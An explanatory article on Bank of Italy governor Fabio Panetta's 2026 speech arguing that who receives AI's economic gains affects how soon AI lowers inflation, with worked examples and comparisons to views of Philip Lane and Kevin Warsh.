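# Fabio Panetta on who gains from AI, and what that means for inflation

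## What Panetta said in Kyiv, and the economic terms it depends on

On 21 September 2026 Fabio Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, gave a speech on what artificial intelligence means for central banks. He said central banks need to understand who benefits from AI, because the distribution of the gains will help shape total spending in the economy, and through it inflation.

Panetta gave the speech at the tenth annual research conference of the National Bank of Ukraine and Narodowy Bank Polski, the Polish central bank. The Bank of Italy lists it as *La sfida dell'innovazione* (2026), "the challenge of innovation", and gives Kyiv as the place. The organisers had planned to meet there, but according to LB.ua's *Національний банк підбив підсумки щорічної дослідницької конференції під час відкритої дискусії* (2026), they moved the conference online because Russian attacks had intensified.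 More than 60 speakers from over 20 countries took part, including Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), and Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics who has written on who gains from new technology.

Panetta wrote the speech in English. This account relies on press reports from the same day: a Reuters story, an Italian story by Radiocor, whose quotations are translations, and a longer English article by Christian Nordqvist for the website Market Business News.

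Panetta has led the Bank of Italy since November 2023. Before that, he spent almost four years on the ECB's Executive Board, where he oversaw the work on a digital euro. He had spoken about AI before September. At the Bank of Italy's annual assembly in May, he presented it as a remedy for Italy's chronically weak productivity. The Next Web's *Bank of Italy says it is talking to the world's big AI firms* highlighted his remark that the bank was in contact with the leading AI developers.

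Reuters called him "ECB's Panetta" in its headline, which is accurate but slightly misleading, because a speech by him does not commit the ECB to anything. As governor of a euro area central bank, he sits on the ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area. The Council consists of the six Executive Board members and the governors of the national central banks, 21 of them since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026. The governors sit in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries, and take turns to vote. The Council decides by majority, though it usually looks for consensus first. Investors read members' speeches closely to learn how each of them is thinking. Panetta's speech of 21 September made no announcement, but presented an argument about how to analyse AI.

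### Credibility and the word "understand"

Panetta built the speech around credibility, meaning the public's belief that a central bank will do what it has promised. If firms and unions trust that inflation will return to 2%, they set prices and wages on that assumption, and the central bank can then bring inflation down without keeping interest rates as high.

Panetta argued that a central bank cannot acquire credibility once a crisis has broken out, according to the Italian agency report *Panetta* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor). He said that sound institutions, rigorous economic policy and a willingness to carry through difficult reforms build credibility over years, and extreme circumstances then test it. The point suited his audience. Ukraine's economy shrank by almost 30% after the full-scale invasion, and the governor of its central bank, Andriy Pyshnyi, thinks the usual vocabulary of demand,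 supply and financial shocks, measured in tenths of a percentage point, no longer covers what the bank has faced (Статус, *НБУ та Нацбанк Польщі провели онлайн X дослідницьку конференцію*, 2026).

Panetta then argued that stable prices and independence from government are no longer enough to earn a central bank credibility. It must also be able to understand deep changes in the economy and respond to them without losing sight of its mandate. Reuters' *AI gains' distribution will shape inflation, ECB's Panetta says* (2026) puts this more bluntly: central banks "cannot remain on the sidelines". The speech discussed two such changes, AI and the splitting of the world economy into rival blocs. La Stampa's *L'avviso di Panetta* put the split first in its headline.

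He had been moving towards this for some months. In *Playing the long game*, a speech at a research conference in Rome in July, Panetta (2026) said that his earlier description of the early 2020s as an exceptional run of shocks and structural changes now seemed almost cautious. Such upheaval, he argued, had become a lasting feature of the world economy. If that is right, a central bank cannot wait for normal conditions to return before it updates its picture of how the economy works.

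According to Radiocor's account of the speech, AI affects a central bank's work in two ways. It can improve the bank's tools, for instance by extracting information from large, unstructured datasets and finding patterns that older methods miss, which should make forecasts better. It is also changing the economy that the forecasts describe, which Panetta considered more fundamental. AI will affect both demand and supply, over very different lengths of time, and he said that working out what this implies for growth and inflation is far from simple.

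Reuters' report of Panetta's main claim uses the verb "understand". Headline words such as "urge" and "track" make the request sound larger than it was. To understand the gains from AI, a central bank needs a view of how they affect spending. This is a more modest demand than tracking them, which would require regular statistics on who receives them, and it fits more easily within the bank's existing job.

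### How the ECB steers inflation

The EU treaties make price stability the ECB's primary objective. Since 2021 the Governing Council has pursued this by aiming for consumer prices to rise by 2% a year over the medium term, and it regards inflation below that rate as equally unwelcome as inflation above it.

Its main instrument is the deposit rate, the interest that commercial banks earn on money they leave overnight at the central bank. Banks won't lend to each other for much less than they can earn there without risk, so when the Council raises the deposit rate, other short-term rates rise too, and the rates on mortgages and business loans tend to follow. For a family that owes €200,000 on a variable-rate mortgage, a rise of a quarter of a percentage point, the usual step, adds about €500 a year in interest, leaving less to spend on other things. Firms also put off some investments, and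 savers have a little more reason to save. The full effect on prices can take a year or two, so the Council has to consider the inflation it expects as well as current inflation. The timing of AI's effect on prices therefore matters as well as its direction.

What the deposit rate works on is aggregate demand: all spending on an economy's output. Economists write it as

*aggregate demand = consumption + investment + government purchases + (exports − imports).*

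Potential output, or capacity, is what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. Suppose a bakery's oven and staff can turn out 500 loaves a day. If customers want 450, the baker has no reason to raise the price and may offer a discount in the afternoon. If they want 550, she pays overtime, sells out by noon and soon raises the price. A better oven that let her bake 600 would remove the pressure on the price, provided customers did not start asking for 650. Much of the disagreement about AI and inflation concerns this last condition. AI should raise potential output, but whether inflation falls depends on what happens to spending in the meantime.

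Disinflation is a fall in the rate of inflation. People often confuse it with deflation, a fall in prices, which the ECB also wants to avoid. If inflation is 5%, a €2.00 cup of coffee costs €2.10 a year later. If inflation then drops to 2%, the cup costs about €2.14 the year after, so its price is still rising, but more slowly. When Panetta spoke of the disinflationary effects of AI, he meant that AI could slow the rise in prices.

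Economists judge whether an interest rate is high or low by comparing it with the natural rate of interest, or r-star, which is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If the deposit rate is 2.5% and people expect inflation of 2%, the inflation-adjusted rate is 0.5%. That rate is neutral if r-star is 0.5%, stimulates demand if r-star is 1.5%, and restrains demand if r-star is −0.5%. Nobody can observe r-star, so economists estimate it with models, which disagree with one another. AI makes it harder to estimate, because a technology that changes how much firms invest and households save may well change r-star too. Nordqvist (2026), in *Bank of Italy says the way AI gains are shared could affect inflation*, reported that Panetta would give such estimates less weight in rate decisions than actual movements in activity, demand and inflation.

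### Interest rates and the energy shock of 2026

Inflation was already a problem when Panetta spoke, but AI had little to do with it. Conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. In *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation*, a speech to Italy's banking association on 15 July, Panetta (2026) described two opposing forces acting on the world economy. One was the energy shock, which had also raised uncertainty and revived worries about supply bottlenecks. The other was the spread of AI, which was supporting investment, trade in high-tech goods and services, and share prices. Higher share prices had made households wealthier, so they were consuming more.

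An energy shock is difficult for a central bank because it raises prices and weakens the economy at the same time, and higher interest rates do not increase the supply of oil or gas. The Council can try to prevent a second round, in which workers ask for higher wages to cover their fuel bills and firms raise their own prices to cover the wages. Panetta took that view in public on 29 May, saying that the ECB would act in a "timely and measured" way to stop the shock from turning into persistent inflation, and that the outlook appeared to call for a "recalibration" of policy.

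By then many policymakers had signalled a need for action, and observers widely expected the Council to raise rates at its meeting on 10 and 11 June, according to Report's *ECB will act to head off persistent inflation, Panetta says* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story. A rise would reverse the Council's direction, since it had cut the deposit rate eight times between June 2024 and June 2025, from 4% to 2%.

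All this made the question about AI more urgent. A central bank with inflation at its target could wait to see which effect of AI came first, but one trying to keep an energy shock from spreading has less room to wait. AI would add to the inflationary pressure the bank already faces if spending rose before output, but would ease that pressure if the disinflationary effect came first.

### From income to spending

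The remaining terms concern income: who gets it, and how much of it they spend.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes mainly to owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. Suppose a translation agency earns €100,000 in a year after paying its suppliers, and pays its staff €60,000 of that. Its labour share is 60%. If the agency buys AI software, earns €150,000 the next year and pays its staff €75,000, its labour share drops to 50% even though the staff earn more. The labour share can therefore fall while wages rise, so a claim about one is not evidence about the other.

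Which way AI pushes the labour share depends partly on what firms use it for. Automation, in which AI does tasks that workers did before, lowers the demand for their labour. New tasks, which AI creates or makes worthwhile for people to do, raise the demand for labour. The agency's software might draft the routine contracts that two of its translators used to handle. It might also make thousands of product manuals worth translating that nobody would have paid to translate by hand, giving the agency a reason to hire people to check them. In Panetta's view, the balance between automation and new tasks decides how soon AI lowers inflation, but he did not forecast which would prevail.

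The link from income to demand is the marginal propensity to consume, the part of an extra euro of income that a household spends:

*marginal propensity to consume = change in consumption ÷ change in income.*

Someone who spends €600 of a €1,000 bonus and saves the rest has a marginal propensity to consume of 0.6. The figure differs between households. A family that runs short before the end of the month will spend most of any extra money, while a rich one may save most of it.

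A made-up example shows why this matters to a central bank. Suppose AI adds €100 million to a country's income. If all of it goes to people with a marginal propensity to consume of 0.6, consumption rises by €60 million. If it goes to people with a marginal propensity of 0.2, consumption rises by €20 million. Output grows by the same amount in both cases, but household spending puts much more pressure on prices in the first. The example leaves out, among other things, what firms do with the profits they keep. A firm that spends them on a new data centre adds to aggregate demand, just as a household does when it buys a car.

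People also change their spending before their income changes. When future income becomes less certain, they save more, which is called precautionary saving. One of the agency's translators hears that her employer is testing the software and decides to keep her old car for another two years. The car dealer loses a sale even though neither her pay nor the labour share has changed. A colleague who expects the software to make him more valuable may instead buy a car now, on credit, ahead of a pay rise.

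## Panetta's argument: who receives the gains decides how soon AI lowers inflation

In Panetta's view, how soon AI lowers inflation depends partly on whether the translator who keeps her old car is more typical than her colleague who buys a new one on credit.

In Nordqvist's account, Panetta accepted that AI could lower inflation over a longer period, because higher productivity could expand what an economy can produce, which would usually ease the pressure on prices. He questioned how quickly this would happen. In the countries at the technological frontier, firms are already bidding for computing capacity, energy and specialised workers, and prices can rise until the supply of these expands. Household spending can lengthen or shorten that period, so it matters which households expect to gain.

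### New tasks or automation

On the first of Panetta's two paths, firms use AI mainly in ways that create new tasks for people. These tasks complement workers' skills, so employers want more labour and have to pay more for it. Workers come to expect higher earnings, and some of them spend part of the money before it arrives. Output has not yet caught up, because firms are still learning to use AI or have not started. Ropele and Tagliabracci, in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, found that adoption was still limited in 2024 even among Italian firms with at least 50 employees. Spending therefore rises while capacity stays roughly the same, and inflationary pressure lasts longer.

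On the second path, firms use AI mainly for automation. They need less labour for the same output, and income shifts towards the owners of capital. Workers become less sure of their jobs and wages, so they save more. Consumption stays weak while capacity grows. Reuters reported that Panetta thought the disinflationary effects could emerge sooner in this case.

The path that workers would prefer would therefore give a central bank more trouble with inflation, at least for a time. That is no reason for a central bank to hope for automation. In July, Panetta recounted that the Governing Council had raised the deposit rate by a quarter of a percentage point in June, when staff at the ECB and the national central banks were projecting inflation of 3.0% for 2026. A little disinflation would have been welcome, but if it came from households' fear and went too far, inflation would fall below the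 Council's target.

The second path contains two mechanisms that economists can easily confuse. First, money shifts from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more of an extra euro. Second, workers who are uncertain about their jobs and wages save more as a precaution, which a central bank that watched only the labour share would miss. Nordqvist's account of the speech links weaker spending mainly to this second mechanism.

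### The task model

The distinction between automation and new tasks is central to a model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers from 2018 onwards. Acemoglu later shared a Nobel prize with Simon Johnson, who spoke at the same conference as Panetta.

Acemoglu and Restrepo broke production down into tasks, whereas older models described it as a mixture of labour and capital. To deliver a translation, for example, an agency has to draft the text, check the terminology, lay out the pages and deal with the client. For each task that a machine can do, the firm chooses the machine or a person, whichever is cheaper.

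Now put all the tasks in the economy on a line, with those best suited to machines at the bottom and those best suited to people at the top. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always one. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, where each task takes a fixed share of total spending,

*labour share = N − I.*

Automation moves I up, so people do fewer of the tasks and the labour share falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this displacement. New tasks move N up by appearing at the top of the line, while old tasks that machines already do drop off the bottom. The labour share then rises, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

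Neither effect alone settles what workers earn, because

*total pay = labour share × output.*

Suppose an economy has an output of 100, and people do 60 of every 100 tasks and so earn 60. If AI automates three of their tasks and raises output to 104, the labour share falls to 57% of output and total pay falls to 59.3. Output would have to rise by more than 5% for total pay to increase. If AI instead creates three new tasks for people, with the same growth in output, their pay rises to 65.5. If it does both, the labour share stays at 60% and pay grows in line with output, to 62.4.

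Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about what they call "so-so" automation, in which a machine is just cheap enough to replace a worker but hardly better at the job. A telephone menu that replaces a receptionist might be an example. The worker loses income, and the economy gains little output. This is an unattractive version of Panetta's second path, because nearly all the downward pressure on prices comes from weak spending rather than greater capacity.

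New tasks have created many jobs over the long run. At the Bank of Italy's assembly in May, Panetta said that 60% of people in work today perform tasks that did not exist 80 years ago. In the model, the two effects can also come back into balance, because when automation makes labour cheaper, inventors have more reason to look for new uses for it. But that rebalancing may take decades, whereas a change in interest rates has most of its effect within a year or two. Automation could therefore run well ahead of new tasks for longer than any central bank can wait, without contradicting the long-run record.

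### Labour-augmenting and capital-augmenting AI

The ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, had drawn a similar distinction in his speech *AI and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026), in which he asked whether AI would be labour-augmenting or capital-augmenting. A colleague read the speech for him at a dinner in Rome in July, the evening before Panetta addressed the same conference.

Labour-augmenting AI lets the same number of workers produce more. In Lane's account, it raises labour income by an amount that depends on workers' bargaining power and on institutions. This adds to Panetta's first path, because an employer who needs people for new tasks will pay them more only if they can go elsewhere or have a union to negotiate for them. With capital-augmenting AI, the extra income goes to the owners of capital and inequality rises. Demand across the economy then grows less, which reduces AI's upward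 pressure on inflation.

So Lane and Panetta agree about demand, but their categories differ. Automation moves a task from a person to a machine. Capital-augmenting technology, in the strict sense, makes machines better at the tasks they already do, and it can have the opposite effect on the labour share. The full version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's relation shows why:

*labour share = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × (k ÷ w)^(1 − σ)].*

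Here Γ is the share of tasks that people do, k is the cost of getting a unit of work from a machine, and w is the cost of getting one from a person. The symbol σ measures how easily the economy can replace one task with more of another. If σ equals one, the expression reduces to Γ, the simple version above.

Better machines lower k. If σ is above one, the labour share then falls, as Lane supposed; if σ is below one, it rises. For example, an agency whose software drafts twice as fast still needs somebody to check every page, so the checker becomes the bottleneck and can ask for higher pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a σ slightly below one in their calculations. In this simple setting, better machines also raise wages whatever the value of σ, because each worker has more effective equipment, whereas automation can cut wages.

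To tell which of Panetta's paths an economy is on, a central bank needs to know whether firms are giving AI systems tasks that people used to do. News that the systems have become faster or cheaper is of little help.

Lane was also more doubtful than Panetta that anyone would spend early. He thought it more plausible that households would learn about the gains from AI as they happened and adjust their spending slowly, because people are slow to change their habits and uncertain what AI will do to their own incomes. This would strongly reduce the early inflationary effect. He argued that households would start spending at once and push inflation up during the transition if they knew exactly how much AI would raise their incomes, but he did not find this realistic.

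### An illustrative example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the argument and shows how much depends on early spending. An economy has an output of 100. Everyone knows that AI will eventually add 4 to it, but this year AI adds only 1. Workers spend 80% of any extra income, and owners of capital spend 30%. Investment, government purchases and trade do not change.

If workers get 3 of the 4 and owners get 1, the gain eventually adds (3 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.3) = 2.7 to household spending. If workers get 1 and owners get 3, it adds (1 × 0.8) + (3 × 0.3) = 1.7. In both cases households bring forward half of this spending to the current year, but in the second, workers also worry about their jobs and save an extra 0.5.

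| | Workers gain most | Owners gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Split of the gain, workers to owners | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Extra spending in the end | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Half of it, spent this year | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| Less precautionary saving | 0 | 0.5 |
| Extra demand this year | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Extra capacity this year | 1 | 1 |
| Demand minus capacity | +0.35 | −0.65 |

The same technology pushes prices up in one column and down in the other, yet the two economies would look much alike in the statistics. If workers started with 60 of the 100, their share of the final 104 would be 60.6% in the first case and 58.7% in the second. Their total pay would rise in both cases, and a gap of less than two percentage points would be hard to interpret while it was opening.

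The result depends heavily on the assumption that people spend half of the money early. If they brought forward only a quarter, extra demand would be below 1 in both columns, and AI would lower inflation whoever gained. If they spent all of it at once, demand would exceed capacity in both, even after the precautionary saving. Without that saving, the split determines whether AI raises or lowers inflation only if households bring forward between about 37% and 59% of their spending. Outside that range, it affects only the strength of the pressure. Lane's slow learners would probably be below the range.

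Economists at Panetta's own bank have shown that timing can reverse AI's effect on inflation even without a division between workers and owners. Ferrero (2026), in *AI and Monetary Policy Strategy*, presented their preliminary simulations at a Bank of England conference in June. They used a standard model of the euro area, of a kind that usually treats all households as one, and Ferrero's slides show no division between workers and owners. When productivity jumped by 1% overnight, supply rose immediately, habits held back demand, and inflation fell. When productivity improved gradually over five years and people expected it, demand could run ahead of supply.

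This limits Panetta's claim without refuting it. Who receives the gains affects how much people spend and, through their expectations, how soon they spend it. It is one influence among several, which fits the Reuters wording that the distribution of the gains will "help shape" demand and inflation.

The 0.5 of precautionary saving is the least certain number in the example, though there is some reason to take the mechanism seriously. In his July speech in Rome, Panetta said that European households had continued to save more in 2025 than before the pandemic, which he took as a sign that they were preparing for a more uncertain future. But American tariffs rose and Chinese competition grew stronger that year, so we can't infer from the saving how people react to AI. Also, not everyone who expected higher pay could spend it early. A family that spends nearly every extra euro often does so because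 it has no savings and little access to credit, so it may have to wait for the money.

### What happens to the owners' savings

The example's most important omission is any change in investment. Owners save 2.1 of the 3 they eventually receive in the second case. If firms use that money to build data centres or buy equipment, it adds to aggregate demand. An extra 0.65 of investment this year would close the gap between demand and capacity in the second column. Anything more would make automation inflationary too, for as long as the spending lasted.

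But savings don't automatically become investment. Buying existing shares from another owner finances no new investment, and a firm needs customers or cheaper finance before it will build a data centre, however much its shareholders save. If households want to save more and firms do not want to invest more, the natural rate of interest (r-star) falls, and a central bank that keeps its own rate unchanged then restrains the economy more than it intends. In a footnote to the July speech, Panetta said that AI may raise r-star by boosting productivity and investment, or lower it by increasing inequality or firms' mark-ups, the margins they add to their costs.

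Drawing on work by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, Lane described an economy in which these forces act one after the other. The economy moves to a much larger stock of capital because investors expect it to. At first, investment surges and interest rates are high. Later, capital is abundant, most of the income goes to owners who save a lot of it, and interest rates fall sharply. The shift of income towards owners weakens demand, as in Panetta's second path, but only after a period of strong demand. A loss of confidence could also end the sequence in a crash. Evidence on AI spending is needed to judge whether the present investment boom fits this description, but the possibility that it does weakens the claim that automation brings disinflation *sooner*.

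Share prices cause a further difficulty. The households Panetta described to the Italian bankers, who consume more because their shares have risen, own capital and are spending gains that AI has yet to produce. A shareholder can sell a share today at a price that already includes the profits investors expect in 2035, but a worker cannot easily sell a claim on her 2035 wages. Gains that go to owners may therefore be easier to spend early than gains that go to workers.

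This effect could be large enough to reverse the example's result. A permanent increase of 3 a year in profits is worth 60 today if investors discount it at 5%. In the second column, owners spend 0.45 this year, less than one cent per euro of new wealth. If they spent two cents, they would add 1.2 to demand. Total extra demand would then be 1.1, slightly above the extra capacity, even with workers saving out of fear. These figures are also only illustrative, but they show that owners who spend little of their income will not necessarily spend little when their wealth rises all at once.

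### Higher wages and cheaper goods

Panetta's argument, as the press reported it, treats higher pay as income that workers can spend. To an employer it is also a cost. What matters for prices is the cost of labour in each unit of output:

*unit labour cost = pay per worker ÷ output per worker.*

If firms compete for people who can do the new tasks, and pay rises by 3% while output per worker rises by 1%, unit labour cost rises by about 2%. Firms can then accept lower margins or raise their prices. Automation usually lowers unit labour cost, because firms need fewer workers for the same output. On both of Panetta's paths, labour costs therefore push prices in the same direction as spending does, which somewhat strengthens his conclusion. The extra pressure on the first path fades once productivity catches up with pay.

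Companies do not always pass lower costs on to customers, though. For example, an agency charges €100 for a translation that costs it €90 to produce, and AI cuts the cost to €70. If its rivals have the same software, competition may push the price down to €80, and the customer saves €20. If the agency has no serious rivals, it can leave the price at €100, and its owners keep the €20. In the second case, income moves to the owners of capital, as on Panetta's automation path, but the price does not fall. Any disinflation has to come indirectly, from the owners' reluctance to spend. Both the size of the owners' gain and the reason for it therefore matter to a central bank.

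Dividing the gains between workers and owners leaves out buyers. Like the customer who saves €20, they can gain from AI without any extra pay or profit. If a worker spends her full €2,000 monthly pay and the things she buys become 2% cheaper, she can buy the same things for €1,960 and has €40 left. She may spend it on a restaurant meal or a haircut, which AI does little to make cheaper, and so support prices there. Cheaper goods therefore lower inflation directly, but buyers spend some of what they save, which adds to demand.

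This makes the second path less bad for workers whose pay stays the same, provided they keep their jobs. It helps a worker who expects to lose her job less, because a 2% saving on her shopping is small compared with the risk of having no wage. She may well put the €40 in the bank.

### Both paths at once

Both paths can occur in the same economy. According to Nordqvist, Panetta expected the effects to be uneven across workers, firms and sectors. A bank may automate its call centre while an engineering company hires people to supervise AI design tools, and both effects may occur among different staff in the same office.

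A central bank could ignore the two effects if they cancelled out exactly, but there are reasons to think they would not. Employers raise pay when they cannot find workers, but rarely cut it when they have too many. A shortage of engineers can therefore push up wages and prices in one sector without an equal fall elsewhere, so an even mixture of new tasks and automation might still be mildly inflationary. Fear of losing work, however, pushes inflation down. It can spread from call-centre workers to accountants and lawyers whose jobs AI has not touched, and all of them may start saving, including some who will turn out to gain.

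The mixture may also change with the state of the economy. Lane warned that AI could intensify job losses in a recession by offering firms a substitute for labour. Firms that kept their staff in good years might automate when sales fell. Workers would then cut their spending when demand was already weak, and a disinflationary effect that had been small in normal times could become large. A persistent energy shock could contribute to such a downturn, but it could also slow the building and adoption of AI, which needs a lot of power. Lane listed both as risks and did not say which would be stronger.

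## The view that AI will lower inflation and make room for lower interest rates

Panetta accepted that AI could lower inflation in the long run but questioned how soon it would. Others expect AI to raise output so much and so soon that they think central banks should plan for it now. The most prominent is Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, in May 2026. His argument combines two claims that need separate tests: that AI will lower inflation, and that interest rates can then be lower than they would otherwise have to be.

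### Warsh's case

Warsh made this case in the Wall Street Journal in late 2025, before he took office, writing that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force". *Reforming the Federal Reserve* (Hetzel, 2026) quotes the article at length. Warsh called on the Fed to abandon the "dogma" that inflation comes from an economy that grows too much and workers who earn too much, and blamed excessive government spending and money printing instead. He expected higher productivity to raise real wages considerably.

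In an interview that December, quoted in GlobeSt (2026), he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" and said that "productivity gains are the predecessor to wage gains". If pay reliably follows productivity, workers will eventually get their share, so the division of the gains matters less on his view than on Panetta's. The central bank still has to judge the size and timing of the productivity gain correctly.

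Warsh worried that the Fed would act too late. Official figures might take years to confirm that the economy can grow by 3% a year without causing inflation, rather than the 2% everyone had assumed. If the Fed waited for them, it would be "late easing", a phrase Hetzel also quotes, and would hold back growth needlessly.

### How pay can rise faster than prices

The mechanism works through unit labour cost. For small changes,

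*growth in unit labour cost ≈ growth in pay − growth in productivity.*

Suppose a warehouse pays a packer €20 an hour and she packs 40 parcels an hour, so the labour in each parcel costs 50 cents. Her pay then rises by 4%, to €20.80, and better software lets her pack 3% more, or 41.2 parcels an hour. The labour in each parcel now costs about 50.5 cents, 1% more than before. If the firm raises its price by the same 1%, her pay buys about 3% more. If her productivity had risen by only 1%, the labour in each parcel would have cost about 51.5 cents, 3% more than at the start.

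A central bank with a 2% inflation target can therefore accept pay growth of 5% when productivity grows by 3%, but not when it grows by 1%. If productivity grows by 3% and pay by only 4%, inflation would tend to settle about one percentage point below the target, and the bank would have a reason to cut rates.

All this assumes that prices follow labour costs. The labour share is unit labour cost divided by the price of a unit of output, so

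*growth in the labour share ≈ growth in unit labour cost − growth in prices.*

If unit labour cost and prices both rise by 1%, the labour share does not change. If firms raise prices by 2% instead, inflation is a point higher and a labour share of 60% falls to about 59.4%. How the gains from AI are distributed is secondary for inflation only if competition forces firms to pass their savings on. The translation agency did not have to do so because it had no serious rivals.

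Warsh (2026) described American profit margins as "quite elevated, relative to history" in *In Our Time*, a speech at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole in August. Profits at the large companies in the S&P 500 share index had grown by more than 20% in a year. Companies that sell chips and computing power to the AI industry may account for much of that growth, so it doesn't show that firms using AI are keeping the savings. But these figures give no sign yet that competition is squeezing margins.

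In the same speech Warsh said that wage growth had not been a reliable guide to future inflation for a very long time. That supports his view that well-paid workers do not cause inflation. It also weakens the argument that AI will lower inflation by slowing growth in labour costs, because if faster pay growth does little to raise prices, this slowdown may do little to restrain them.

### What Greenspan did in the 1990s

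People who hold this view usually cite the Fed under Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006. Harici's *Trump's Fed pick Kevin Warsh signals aggressive rate cuts*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Warsh recalled Greenspan relying on "anecdotal and quite esoteric data". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also invoked Greenspan in January 2026, when he said that the president wanted a Fed chair with "an open, Greenspan-like mind" (Fortune, 2026).

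By the summer of 1996 American unemployment had fallen to little more than 5%, and many economists, including some on the Fed's rate-setting committee, expected inflation to pick up. Greenspan doubted it. Companies' profit margins were growing even though pay was rising and inflation was not picking up. That was hard to explain unless output per hour was rising faster than the official figures indicated. His staff broke those figures down by industry, and the breakdown implied that productivity in much of the service sector had been falling for years, which he did not believe. That September the committee left its main interest rate at 5.25%.

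He turned out to be right. Output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, but it grew by more than 2.5% a year in the second half of the 1990s. Unemployment fell to 4%. Consumer price inflation fell from about 3% in 1996 to 1.6% in 1998, then rose to 3.4% in 2000, when oil was more expensive.

Greenspan's bet, however, was that the Fed could avoid *raising* rates. The Fed had doubled its rate from 3% to 6% in the year to February 1995, then cut it to 5.25%. It raised the rate once in 1997, cut it to 4.75% during the financial turmoil of autumn 1998, and then raised it in steps to 6.5% by May 2000. In early 1998, with the rate at 5.5% and inflation at about 1.6%, the inflation-adjusted rate was nearly 4%. In September 2026, with the rate just under 4% and inflation at about 3.6%, the inflation-adjusted rate was roughly 0.25%. A Fed chair who wanted to copy Greenspan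 would then have had little reason to cut.

Economists also disagree about how much productivity contributed to the low inflation. The dollar was strong, the Asian financial crisis made imports cheaper, and oil prices collapsed in 1998. The federal budget moved into surplus, which restrained demand. Meanwhile, share prices rose higher than new technology could justify, and a crash and a recession followed. Some critics think higher interest rates would have limited the damage.

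Hetzel, a former Fed economist, draws almost the opposite lesson from the period. He argues that prices stayed stable in the Greenspan years because the Fed kept its credibility by raising rates before inflation appeared, whenever the economy was using its workers and machines more and more intensively. He concludes that nothing in this record justifies assuming that AI should bring lower rates.

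In *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI* (Schnabel, 2026), a speech given in New York in March, Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's Executive Board accepted that Greenspan saw the change before it reached the headline statistics. But she pointed out that productivity data already showed signs of acceleration by the mid-1990s, so the Fed was not relying on purely hypothetical gains. In her view, central banks now have less evidence, at least in the euro area.

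### How fast productivity is growing, and how much of that is AI

American productivity has improved. The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026) reported that output per hour grew by about 2.2% in 2025, and said this looked more like a recovery from a weak period than a step change. Stanford Review, a student publication, put the figure at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. This half-point gap is about as large as some economists' estimates of AI's entire effect. In November 2026 Warsh himself said productivity growth had been reasonably strong but "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside", according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

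Euro area productivity growth was still subdued when Schnabel spoke in March.

Economists also cannot confidently credit the American improvement to AI. Newsquawk, a financial news summary service, reported that Warsh himself thought productivity growth was already strong before the gains from AI adoption. Total output per hour rises for many reasons at once, including new equipment and a shift of workers towards more productive firms, and the national accounts do not separate out AI's contribution.

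The clearest evidence comes from comparing people or firms with and without the technology. In a March speech, *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026) described several such studies. In one experiment, access to ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the result by 18%. When a company gave an AI assistant to more than 5,000 customer support agents, they resolved 15% more issues an hour. A study of EU firms found a 4% gain from adopting AI, with no loss of jobs. These comparisons isolate AI's effect fairly well, but only in the work they cover. If support agents do 1% of all the work in an economy, a 15% gain there adds 0.15% to output.

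To estimate AI's effect on the whole economy, researchers often add up the savings on individual tasks. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI could profitably take over within ten years by the average cost saving. With round numbers close to his, if AI takes over 5% of the work and cuts its cost by 14%, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7% over the decade. Other forecasters assume wider use or larger savings. Lane compared Acemoglu's result with estimates from the bank Goldman Sachs, the consultancy McKinsey, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the economists Philippe Aghion and Antonin Bergeaud.

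| Forecaster | Year | What AI adds to productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | About 1.5 percentage points a year |
| McKinsey, including other automation | 2023 | Up to 3.4 points a year |
| Aghion and a co-author | 2024 | 0.68 points a year |
| Bergaud, for the euro area | 2024 | 0.29 points a year |
| OECD, for countries that adopt AI widely | 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Acemoglu | 2025 | At most 0.66% in total over ten years |

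The figures are not strictly comparable, because some measure output per worker or hour and others measure output relative to labour and capital together, but the range is still wide. If pay growth did not change, the lowest figure would reduce annual growth in unit labour costs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little for a central bank to notice. The OECD's upper figure would reduce it by more than a percentage point.

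All of these estimates predate the faster progress of 2026. At Jackson Hole, Warsh said AI had advanced faster than even its evangelists had predicted a couple of years earlier. AI agents that complete long tasks on their own may widen the range of work worth giving to AI. If AI took over 20% of the work and cut its cost by 30%, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of 6% over ten years, about nine times his own result. A central bank that still relies on the cautious estimates of 2024 and 2025 may therefore be underestimating the gains.

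But the gain also depends on how firms use AI, since what AI can do sets only an upper limit. In the ECB's consumer survey, the share of euro area employees using AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, much faster than the internet or personal computers spread. That share includes employees who occasionally ask a chatbot to tidy an email as well as those whose firms have reorganised the whole office around AI. Spending is a stricter measure of use. Warsh cited reports that the two leading AI companies were selling access to their models at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, over six times as much as a year earlier. By the second half of 2026, businesses and individuals were paying for AI on a large scale, although nobody could yet say how much extra output they were getting from it.

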